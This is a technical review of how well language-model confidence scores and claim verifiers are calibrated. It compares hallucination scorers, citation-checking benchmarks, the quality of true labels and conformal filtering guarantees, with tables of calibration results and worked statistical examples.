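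The simplest scorers compare a claim with ten new responses to the same prompt. Bouchard and colleagues recommend one of these, the entailment score, as a default. Another averages the probability that each response does not contradict the claim, so a claim that the other responses never mention gets a high score.

Question-based scorers have a model turn the claim into a question. The original model answers it six times, and the score measures how well the other five answers agree with the first. The exact-match version counts only identical answers as agreement.

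Graph-based scorers, such as the PageRank scorer, score a claim by its position in a network of claims and responses. Closeness centrality, for example, is high for a claim a short distance from the rest of the network. The last scorer prompts a model to choose one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)".

The table shows results for the biographies. Each cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE), then the Brier score.

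| Model | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Closeness centrality | Stated confidence | Exact match of answers | Same score for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0 / 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0 / 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0 / 0.23 |
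| GPT-4o | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0 / 0.16 |
| Llama 4 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0 / 0.22 |

Entailment is the most consistent across models, with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15. Exact match has an ECE of 0.32 to 0.44, probably because it counts "1969" and "in 1969" as disagreement and so gives low scores to true claims. Even the entailment scores are much too inaccurate for the editor who should publish only above 0.98.

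The last column, which is not from the study, shows the Brier score if every claim got a score equal to the model's overall accuracy. That accuracy was between 65% and 79% on the biographies. Entailment has a lower Brier score than this constant for every model except GPT-4o, but usually not by much.

On the science and geography prompts, the ECE of entailment rose to between 0.14 and 0.17, and no scorer beat the constant by more than about 0.01. For both Gemini models, all 14 scorers did worse than the constant. The scores did contain information about which claims were true (the AUROC for entailment was 0.67 to 0.72), but miscalibration added more error than this information removed. A calibration map fitted on labelled claims could remove most of the added error. Without one, a reader would do better to assume that each claim is as reliable as the average claim than to treat these scores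 as probabilities.

On these prompts, ECE varied most between models for stated confidence, from 0.06 for Llama 4 to 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stated confidence was better calibrated than entailment for GPT-4o on both sets of prompts, but worse at separating true claims from false ones for all five models.

When Bouchard and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of claims, exact match had the lowest ECE in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Exact match tends to give low scores, which were closer to the truth for sentences because only 35% to 58% of them were fully supported, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims. The method did not get better at telling supported text from unsupported text.

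They also used Llama 4's answers to test whether a threshold chosen on one set of prompts works on the other. The F1 score for identifying correct claims fell by at most 0.028, and they concluded that thresholds carry over with little loss. But there was little performance to lose, because even thresholds tuned on the same kind of prompt did little or no better than accepting every claim. Those thresholds reached an F1 of 0.81 to 0.85 on the biographies and 0.84 on the other prompts, while accepting every claim would give about 0.81 and 0.85.

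The labels are uncertain enough to matter here. GPT-4o regraded samples in which Gemini had marked half the claims as supported, and it agreed with 89% to 92% of Gemini's labels. The share it marked as supported differed from Gemini's by up to six percentage points, which is large next to an ECE of 0.10. The grading prompt also counted a claim as unsupported if the Wikipedia article didn't mention it, so part of the measured gap may come from true claims that the article omits. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and none is a frontier model as of late 2026.

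### Newer models checking citations

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested several newer models on the narrower task of deciding whether a bibliography entry was correct or contained invented details. The main test has 1,119 entries, of which 513 are real, mostly from the computer-science bibliography DBLP, and 606 are flawed. Most of the flawed entries are real ones that the researchers altered, for instance by swapping the authors or changing a word in the title, so the right answer is usually known from how the entry was made. Twelve models judged the entries without looking anything up and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each verdict.

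The ECE in this study compares the verifier's confidence in its verdicts with how often they are right. This can make a verifier look better than an ECE that compares claim scores with how often the claims are true. Suppose a verifier scores 100 claims at 0.9, of which 80 are true, and another 100 at 0.1, all of them false. The ECE of the claim scores is 0.10. But the verifier's confidence in each of its 200 verdicts is 0.9, and 180 of them are right, so the ECE of the verdicts is 0. The figures below are therefore not directly comparable with those for long-form text.

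| Model | ECE | Flawed entries caught | Real entries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.041 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.052 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.176 | 61.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.190 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.202 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.279 | 86.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.297 | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.316 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

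The two Claude models are the best evidence that a black-box model's stated confidence can be close to its actual accuracy without any adjustment. GPT-5.4 was slightly worse calibrated than GPT-5.1, so newer models are not always better. A model that rarely flags real entries by mistake can also be poorly calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged the fewest real entries in the table, but it missed more than half of the flawed ones and its ECE was among the worst.

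Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are the newest models in any of these calibration studies, and both are older than GPT-6 Astra. Claude's good results are encouraging for late-2026 models, but results differ so much between companies that frontier models may not all do as well.

For two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, confidence was almost useless for telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Both models had a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. Mean confidence was higher for correct verdicts by only 0.008 for Qwen and 0.001 for DeepSeek. Their accuracy was about 68% and 63%, and subtracting it from 0.95 gives almost exactly their ECE.

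When Kim and colleagues set aside the 10% of entries on which each model's confidence was lowest, the share of real entries wrongly flagged fell from 15.4% to 9.8% for Opus 4.7 and from 16.1% to 11.9% for Sonnet 4.6. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it barely changed, from 70.2% to 69.9%, so an editor could not use that model's scores to choose which verdicts to check.

Even Sonnet's low ECE depends on the share of benchmark entries that are flawed. That share is 54%, and about 87% of Sonnet's flags are correct. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of citations were flawed, which they consider realistic for conference submissions, only about 10% of its flags would be correct, so a flag with the same stated confidence would usually be a false alarm.

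### A method that often loses to its baselines

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, propose scoring each claim with a mixture of two signals. One is how often the claim reappears when the model answers again. The other is a stated confidence on a 14-level scale or, for open models, the average probability of the claim's tokens. They tested the method on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

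The paper concludes that scoring claims separately and then calibrating the scores reduces ECE on factual questions, but its results are less favourable to this method than that suggests. The table compares the method's ECE with that of a simple baseline, the length-adjusted probability the model gave its answer, before and after temperature scaling.

| Model and questions | Answer probability | After temperature scaling | Claim-level method |
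|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.386 | 0.154 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.412 |

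The method did worse than the unadjusted answer probability in six of these eight cases and worse than temperature scaling in seven. The exception is GPT-4o on TriviaQA, where the method's ECE was nearly perfect at 0.006, but its Brier score was 0.208, against 0.163 for the answer probability, and its AUROC was 0.623, against 0.765. The answer probability would be more useful for deciding which answers to check, even though its ECE is 15 times as high.

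Calibration on labelled data did not always help. Platt scaling (logistic calibration) cut the ECE of Llama's answer probability on TriviaQA from 0.046 to 0.013 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.090 to 0.232.

Abbasli and colleagues' other results suggest that the method's scores for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA were too low, although they attribute the failure there to overconfidence. They write that GPT-4o makes fluent claims that are systematically wrong and that the method reproduces the model's confidence in them. But the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible level of strictness, was only 0.002. Good ranking can't explain such a low figure, because the method's AUROC was 0.370, which is worse than guessing. Almost all of the answers must have counted as correct, so an ECE of 0.412 would mean that the scores were far too low.

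If so, the TruthfulQA results are weak evidence of how the method handles confident mistakes, because a verifier that gave every answer a score of 1 would have had an ECE near 0. The study is also limited as evidence about current systems, because none of its six models is newer than DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.

### The same model on a different day

Each of these figures describes one version of a model at one time, and companies sometimes change the model behind a product without changing its name. Kim and colleagues tested the two Claude models on the same entries in May and September 2026. The share of real entries that Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged more than doubled, from 7.2% to 15.4%. The share for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12.7% to 16.1%, and the two models changed places in the overall ranking.

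Prompt wording has a similar effect. In a test of four versions of the prompt on 150 entries, the share of real entries that a model wrongly flagged varied by 10 to 37 percentage points. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the test was still useful for choosing a verifier, but not for stating its error rate.

Ordinary chatbots also give inconsistent answers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is the first report from a project in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff annotated the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the sensitive questions. But in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one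 model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Full Fact judged whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty, but not whether their stated confidence matched how often they were right, so its results can't be converted into an expected calibration error (ECE). They do show a problem with measuring ECE, because a correctness label for a chatbot's answer on Sunday may be wrong for its answer on Monday.

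### Where the gap comes from

Stated confidences tend to bunch on a few round values. None of the six phrases that Bouchard and colleagues offered stands for a value between 80% and 100%, the range that matters most to an editor with a threshold of 0.98. Letting models choose any number from 0 to 1, as Kim and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily help. In their test, four small Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) each had a median confidence of 0.95, yet they called almost every entry flawed, including at least 94% of the real ones.

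A verifier that gives nearly every claim a score of 0.95 is well calibrated on material where it is right 95% of the time and badly calibrated on anything harder. Its expected calibration error (ECE) therefore reflects the difficulty of the test more than how well its scores separate its correct judgements from its mistakes.

Asking a second model to check a claim is less helpful because models share errors. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both wrong on 274 of the 1,119 citations. If their errors had been independent, multiplying their error rates would have predicted only about 132. They gave the same verdict on 894 citations, and that verdict was wrong 31% of the time.

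It is less clear that a model is especially bad at catching its own errors. GPT-5.1 wrote 90 of the flawed citations and caught 66% of them, compared with 85% of those that the researchers made by altering real entries. But GPT-5.1's inventions seem to be harder for other models too: Qwen caught 73% of them and 87% of the altered entries, and DeepSeek caught 72% and 94%. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels about as often when Gemini was grading its own claims as when it was grading GPT-4o's. These results ease the concern that models favour their own claims, but scores based on repeated sampling still stay high whenever a model makes the same mistake each time.

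Missing evidence can be just as misleading, because models often treat it as proof that something is false. Kim and colleagues gave the models 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for the models to have seen in training. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of them, compared with 41% of those from 2021 to 2023. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 60% and 89%. In the same round of tests, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12% and Opus 4.7 flagged 7%, but their training data extend later, so they may have remembered the papers.

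Access to a search tool did not solve this. When Sonnet 4.6 could call a citation-checking program, it wrongly flagged 43% of the real entries, over three times its rate without the program in the same round of tests. The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found nothing, although databases are incomplete. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues searched three databases for each title. Flagging entries missing from any of the databases caught 84% of the flawed entries but also flagged 73% of the real ones. Flagging only entries missing from all three reduced the share of real entries flagged to 5%, but it caught only 25% of the flawed ones, because an entry with the right title and the wrong authors passes the test.

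Better evidence can greatly improve the verdicts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that giving models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best system's macro F1, the average F1 across the possible verdicts, from 0.27 to 0.90. Some of that gain probably came from copying PolitiFact's conclusion, as in Nechita's tests with the full articles. The gain also depends on somebody having already checked the claim. In a separate analysis, Full Fact listed mistakes that chatbots had made before it published its own articles on the subject, so a search could not have found those articles. Evidence can also go out of date, and in Full Fact's benchmark, chatbots presented old policies and figures as current.

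Some claims are too ambiguous to score correctly. In the comparison of scorers, two of the researchers read 410 claims extracted by a language model and found 13 that made sense only with the surrounding text. Question-based scorers can also misjudge claims such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. If the model answers "comedian", the scorer treats the difference as a sign of error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but puts the answer in the question.

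Results for citation checkers also depend on how errors are defined. Kim and colleagues found that the best checker changes depending on whether a real paper listed under the wrong conference counts as fabricated. In a more ordinary case, Full Fact found that several chatbots, when asked about rules that differ between the four nations of the UK, gave one nation's rule as if it applied to all of them. A claim that leaves out the place may be true in Northern Ireland and false in Wales, so the person labelling it has to decide which nation was meant before anyone can measure how far off the score is.

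## Who supplies the true labels, and how many are needed

Recalibration, the Rogan–Gladen correction and conformal filtering all start from claims that somebody has marked true or false. Each method assumes these labels are correct. If they aren't, the recalibrated probabilities, corrected error rates or filtering threshold will be wrong too, and the output won't show the problem.

### How good existing labels are

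Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 statements from their 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document and a label, using language models to decide which labels to recheck. Four models classified every statement, and at least one verdict differed from the original label for 40% of the statements. The researchers then used model judges to assess the reasoning behind the verdicts, and kept only the cases where it looked complete, logical and faithful to the document. That left 344 statements for people to inspect.

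| Result of the inspection | Statements | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The statement was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The label was right and the model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Two researchers examined each case, which took about four minutes. They agreed on only 52.4% of cases at first. A second round separated disagreements caused by careless mistakes from those caused by real ambiguity.

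The first two shares are minimums, because nobody inspected the other 1,405 statements. If the original label was wrong and all four models made the same mistake, the audit missed the error. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the figures to the full benchmarks, because they had already removed vague statements and balanced the labels.

Cleaning the data changed which verifiers looked best. The table shows the top five of the nine they ranked, scored by macro F1.

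| Verifier | Original labels | Rank | Cleaned labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, seemed slightly better than o1 on the original labels but was four points worse on the cleaned ones. Some of this change may come from the audit itself. Language models flagged the labels to review, and the people who settled each case saw a model's reasoning, so the corrections probably favour verdicts that general-purpose models tend to give. Seo and colleagues' ranking excludes the four models that flagged the cases, but other models may have similar tendencies.

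The ambiguous statements are a problem for anyone using a model as a labeller. In the largest category, the document gave incomplete or indirect information. o1 labelled 87% of these statements attributable without worked examples in its prompt, but only 60% with nine examples. A developer could therefore change many labels just by editing the prompt.

Expert labels are better but slow to produce. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours marking errors in model responses, or six minutes per case. A second person verified each label. When three experts repeated the task on a sample, their average F1 against those labels was 95.7.

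### When a model supplies the labels

Labelling 1,000 biographies of 30 claims each would take a person 2,000 hours at four minutes per claim. Min and colleagues paid only about $4 per biography, but their checkers had only Wikipedia to consult. A model can label claims much faster. Chen and colleagues, for example, had gpt-5-nano split the responses into claims and label each one.

Using a model's verdicts as the true labels changes what the conformal guarantee means. Cherian and colleagues write the guarantee in terms of a variable $W$ that is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a model's verdicts replace $W$, the proof still works, but it guarantees only that a chosen share of filtered responses will contain no claim that the labelling model would label false. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a guarantee based on substitute labels does not extend to the true ones.

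If a labelling model approved every claim, the threshold would be 0 and the filter would delete nothing. If the same model also labelled the test responses, 100% of them would appear free of false claims. If one model with one prompt both scored and labelled the claims, the scores would seem to separate true claims from false ones almost perfectly. Held-out data can't reveal either problem unless its labels come from another source.

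Suppose the labelling model finds no false claim in 90% of filtered responses but misses a false claim in 6% of all filtered responses.

| Labelling model's verdict | No false claim | At least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (90%) | 84% | 6% |
| Not clean (10%) | Unknown | Unknown |

Only 84% of the responses are sure to be clean, though the true figure could be as high as 94% because the model may have wrongly rejected some. If the share of missed responses stays at 6%, the developer would have to aim for 96% by the model's standard to be sure of 90%. A 95% guarantee would be impossible, since even a perfect result by the model's standard would ensure only 94%.

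Even a good labeller can miss false claims in 6% of responses. Suppose ten claims survive in each response and 0.7% of the claims that the labeller approves are false, independently of one another. Then about 6.8% of the responses it calls clean will contain a false claim. If it calls 90% of responses clean, that is 6.1% of all responses.

The labeller's average accuracy can also be misleading, because what matters is how often it labels false claims as true when the verifier has scored them highly. This may happen often, since models share many errors. A better check is to have people read a random sample of the filtered responses that were labelled clean. A sample of 200 would estimate the share containing missed errors to within about 3.5 percentage points.

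### When label errors are safe and when they are not

The conformal threshold depends on the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each labelled response. If a labeller marks a true claim false, that score may rise but cannot fall, so the filter may become stricter. Marking a false claim true can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, which may make the filter looser.

The earlier example had nine responses with the values

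$$0,\; 0,\; 0.35,\; 0.50,\; 0.62,\; 0.70,\; 0.81,\; 0.88,\; 0.95,$$

and a threshold of 0.88, the eighth value. Suppose the labeller misses the false claim scored 0.88, and the next false claim in that response scores 0.40. The eighth value is now 0.81. If the labeller instead rejects a true claim scored 0.97 in one of the two clean responses, the eighth value becomes 0.95. For a new response with claims scored 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, the filter would keep four claims after the first mistake and one after the second, compared with three when the labels are right.

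The best-known theory of label errors is more reassuring. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied prediction sets rather than claim filters. In one experiment, they set the threshold with labels from a single person, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 people on roughly 5% of images. The sets were meant to include the majority's label 90% of the time and did so about 93% of the time. The model usually gives wrong labels low probability, so the procedure enlarges the sets to include them, which also makes the sets more likely to include the right label.

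Random errors have a similar effect on a claim filter, but they make it delete a great deal of text. In a response with 28 true claims and two false ones, a labeller who flips 5% of labels at random will mark at least one true claim false about 76% of the time. Many of those claims will have high scores, so the filter can't meet its target by deleting only low-scoring claims.

Einbinder and colleagues also found that one realistic kind of labelling error is unsafe. In a simulation with ten classes, they relabelled members of the rarest class as the most common one, and the share of prediction sets containing the right label fell. Their example is medical data, where a few abnormal cases are likely to be marked normal. Labelling claims from an accurate model is much the same, because few of the claims are false and a careless or credulous labeller will mark those as true. Einbinder and colleagues'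 general advice that users should feel safe with noisy labels is therefore risky for claim filtering.

They also prove that any kind of label error lowers the success rate under at least one scoring rule. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) likewise shows, without assumptions about the kind of error, that label errors can push the rate above or below its target. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to averages such as the share of correct labels that a set leaves out.

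If the developer knows that label errors can change the success rate by at most $\epsilon$, a safe correction is to subtract $\epsilon$ from $\alpha$, as in the move from 90% to 96% above. The 2022 paper prints this correction with the sign reversed, adding approximately $\epsilon$ to $\alpha$, which would loosen the threshold when it needs to be tighter.

A more exact correction is possible if the developer knows how the errors arise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given, and *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) sets out the steps. Suppose that with probability $\beta$, a labeller ignores the claim and picks one of $k$ verdicts at random. If the sets contain $\bar{m}$ verdicts on average, then

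$$\text{share of noisy labels covered} = (1-\beta) \times \text{share of true labels covered} + \beta\,\frac{\bar{m}}{k}.$$

With PolitiFact's six ratings, $\beta = 0.1$ and an average of three ratings per set, sets that cover 90% of the true labels cover $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$ of the noisy ones. A developer who aimed to cover 90% of the noisy labels would get larger sets than are needed to cover 90% of the true ones.

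These corrections assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true label. That is unlikely to hold for claims, since a labeller is much more likely to miss a plausible false claim than an absurd one, and the verifier probably gave the plausible one a high score too.

### Why calibration can't be measured without labels

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, a verifier's outputs can't reveal its calibration error. Suppose a verifier scores 100 claims at 0.9. If 90 of them are true, its calibration error is 0, and if only 40 are true, it is 0.5. The verifier reads the same text in both cases, so its scores, explanations and repeated samples are the same. A method that uses only these outputs must therefore report the same calibration error in both cases, and will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Asking a second model doesn't help, because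 its answers could also be the same in both cases.

Wang puts the worst-case error in estimating calibration error at 0.5 or more for any model, which is slightly too high. That bound requires scores that are off by 1, which happens only if the verifier gives false claims a score of 1 or true claims a score of 0. If every claim scores 0.9, for example, the calibration error can't exceed 0.9, so a method that always estimates it at 0.45 is never off by more than 0.45.

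The proof allows any relationship between scores and truth, including one in which an excellent verifier is suddenly wrong about everything. A developer who has tested similar verifiers on labelled claims has good reason to think that unlikely. So the proof doesn't support Wang's conclusion that self-reported hallucination rates have "zero information-theoretic content". These rates can be informative once somebody has compared such reports with the truth, but only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. The proof also doesn't show that unlabelled scores are useless for ranking. In Wang's tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, all three models were more accurate when they were more confident.

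Wang also reports that confidence usually did not predict the size of the calibration gap, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. But some of these tests had almost no chance of finding a relationship. One correlation of −0.5 has a p-value of 0.67, which is what a sample of three points would give.

A stronger version of the theorem is false as stated. In that version, for any possible calibration error e, every label-free method's estimate is off by at least e/2 for some verifier whose calibration error is exactly e. A method that always reports 0.1 is useless, but it is a counterexample because it is right about every verifier whose calibration error is 0.1. The proof fails because it compares such a verifier with a perfectly calibrated one, which the statement excludes.

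### How many labels each task needs

A conformal threshold needs few labelled responses. If the scores have no ties, the rate a threshold achieves varies across labelled samples according to a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, where $k$ is the threshold's position in the sorted list of $n$ scores. This follows from the same ranking argument as the guarantee. For a target of 80%, this distribution gives the following results.

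| Labelled responses | Standard deviation of the achieved rate | Range for the middle 90% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.6 points | 67% to 92% |
| 100 | 3.9 points | 73% to 86% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 77% to 83% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78% to 82% |

With 25 labeled responses, a developer could easily get a filter that fails a third of the time, while with 1,000, the rate at which the filter succeeds is unlikely to be far from 80%. These numbers don't depend on the quality of the verifier or on how many claims are false.

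The number of responses needed depends on the target failure rate, $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, 1,000 responses give a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the allowed failure rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the allowed rate would take about 9,900 responses, compared with about 400 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

Measuring expected calibration error (ECE) is harder, because random variation within each group of claims looks like miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated verifier scores 400 claims at about 0.98, and a developer sorts them into ten groups of 40. Each group would contain 0.8 false claims on average, but the actual count must be a whole number, so no group's error rate can be exactly 2%. The measured ECE would average about 0.018, almost as large as the 2% error rate, although the true value is 0. With 4,000 claims in ten groups, it would still average about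 0.006.

Wang shows that the best achievable error when estimating ECE from $m$ randomly chosen labels is roughly $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers, and $L$ limits how quickly the gap between score and truth can change as the score changes. Estimating ECE to within $\delta$ therefore takes about $L\varepsilon/\delta^3$ labels. The table uses this formula with $L = 1$ and ignores constant factors, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

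| Share of wrong answers | Labels to estimate ECE within 0.01 | Labels to estimate ECE within the error rate itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 400 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Wang summarises the result as "better models are harder to audit". That is true in the last column, where the required precision becomes stricter as the model improves, but in the middle column, where the precision is fixed, better models need fewer labels. The last column matters more to an editor who publishes only above 0.98, because an ECE estimate that could be off by 0.01 is of little use when only 2% of claims are false.

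Some of the paper's broader claims depend on faulty arithmetic or unrealistic assumptions. Wang defines a "verification horizon", the model size beyond which the available labels can no longer measure calibration usefully, and puts it at about 10 million parameters for a benchmark of 14,000 questions. The formula gives 14,000 parameters, which is also the figure in one of the paper's tables. Neither number is meaningful, because the calculation assumes that a model's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of its number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B would then get fewer than two questions in a million wrong, but Wang measured an error rate of 16%. Wang also claims in an appendix that temperature scaling is about 20 times more data-efficient than estimating ECE directly, based on a ratio of 0.05, but the formula for that ratio gives 0.58 with the numbers provided.

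### Choosing what to label

A developer can get more from a fixed number of labels by choosing carefully which claims to label. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 claims score about 0.98 and the other 500 score about 0.60. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of the low-scoring claims, so if the scores are accurate, the margin of error for that group would be about 21 percentage points. Labelling 200 claims from each group would cut that margin to about 7 points and raise the high-scoring group's margin only from 1.4 to 1.9 points. Sampling this way doesn't bias the calibration estimates as long as the developer chooses claims at random within each group and weights the groups by their real sizes.

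Wang argues that choosing which scores to label also reduces the error in estimating ECE to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, with no dependence on $L$. The proof assumes that the gap between score and truth can stay close to zero only over a narrow range of scores. But $L$ only limits how fast the gap can change, so the gap can stay close to zero over a wide range. For a well-calibrated verifier, it is close to zero everywhere, so the proof fails in the case that matters most to people who use the scores as probabilities. In tests on MMLU, the method estimated the ECE of three models to within about 0.01 using 2,000 chosen labels, but all three models were poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.12 and 0.26.

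For conformal filtering, the developer has to choose which responses to label at random, or correct for how they were chosen. A threshold set using only the responses with the most doubtful claims could be much too strict or too loose for the rest.

The audit by Seo and colleagues suggests a way to clean existing labels with little human work, since people had to inspect only a fifth of the statements. The uninspected labels could still contain errors. Preliminary experiments led Seo and colleagues to expect few, and a developer could test this by checking a random sample. If the developer checked 100 of the 1,405 uninspected labels and found no errors, the error rate across all 1,405 would probably be below 3%, which still allows for about 42 errors.

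### Conformal methods without labels

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, describe a conformal filter for black-box models that needs no true labels. It generates several responses to a question and converts each into a vector that represents its meaning. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors for responses $i$ and $j$, then response $i$ gets the score

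$$\Phi_i = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos^2\theta_{ij}},$$

which is low when the response resembles the others and high when it is unusual. The filter then discards responses above a conformal threshold.

The method guarantees that a new response from the same source will fall below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With a 95% target, the filter therefore keeps at least 95% of responses on average, whether they are true or false. If 30% of all responses are false, at least 26% of those it keeps will be false, even if it discards only false ones.

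The filter can also discard correct responses. Suppose nine of ten responses say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and one says Canberra. If the nine vectors are identical and the tenth is at right angles to them, the Sydney responses score 0.05 and the Canberra response scores 0.68, so the filter would flag the correct answer as the outlier.

In tests on four question-answering datasets and two variants, the responses the filter discarded were on average less similar to the reference answers than the ones it kept. But Pang and colleagues had added noisy outliers to the responses, which makes this kind of filter look better than it might in ordinary use. On the NQ-Open dataset, the filter kept only 89% of responses when the target was 95%. Pang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to small sets of similar responses with nearly tied scores, although in the basic conformal procedure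 ties can only raise the share of responses kept.

Pang and colleagues also offer a way to connect the score to factual accuracy. For each past question, they find how strict the filter must be for the responses it keeps to have less severe errors than those it discards. They then set one level of strictness for new questions. This step needs labels because they measure severity by comparing each response with reference answers. Like ordinary conformal filtering, the filter then runs on new questions without labels.

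## Whether an average guarantee holds for each kind of question

A filter that keeps 90% of responses free of false claims on average can still fail 30% of the time on one kind of question. Suppose four-fifths of prompts ask about well-known people, and 95% of the filtered responses to them contain no false claim. For the other fifth, which ask about obscure people, the figure could be as low as 70% and the average would still be 90%, because $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 70 = 90$. Responses about obscure people would then account for 60% of all failures.

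Conformal filtering doesn't need calibrated scores, but it applies the same threshold to every topic, so miscalibration that differs by topic still matters. If false claims about minor poets tend to get higher scores than false claims about film stars, more of them pass the filter. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the average over all prompts. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. A conditional guarantee is one that holds within each group of prompts.

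The gaps are large in practice. Noh and colleagues ran the basic filter with an 80% target on biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It left 81% of them free of false claims overall, but only 74% of those whose subjects had the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 85% of those with the most-viewed. The success rate also varies with the kind of subject. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested the basic filter with the same target on texts by Gemma 3 12B about eight kinds of subject. It succeeded on 88% of texts about films and 65% of texts about artworks.

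### Why no filter can promise this for every prompt

A guarantee for each individual prompt would be ideal, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. Suppose someone asks a question that isn't in the labelled sample. The sample would look the same whether the claims in the response were all true or all false. To guarantee at least an 80% chance that no false claims remain, whatever the facts, a filter must allow for the possibility that every claim is false. It must therefore delete everything at least 80% of the time.

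*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the equivalent result for numerical predictions, where the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average. Its example is a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If 5% of the patients were under 25, the predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome in a particular kind of case.

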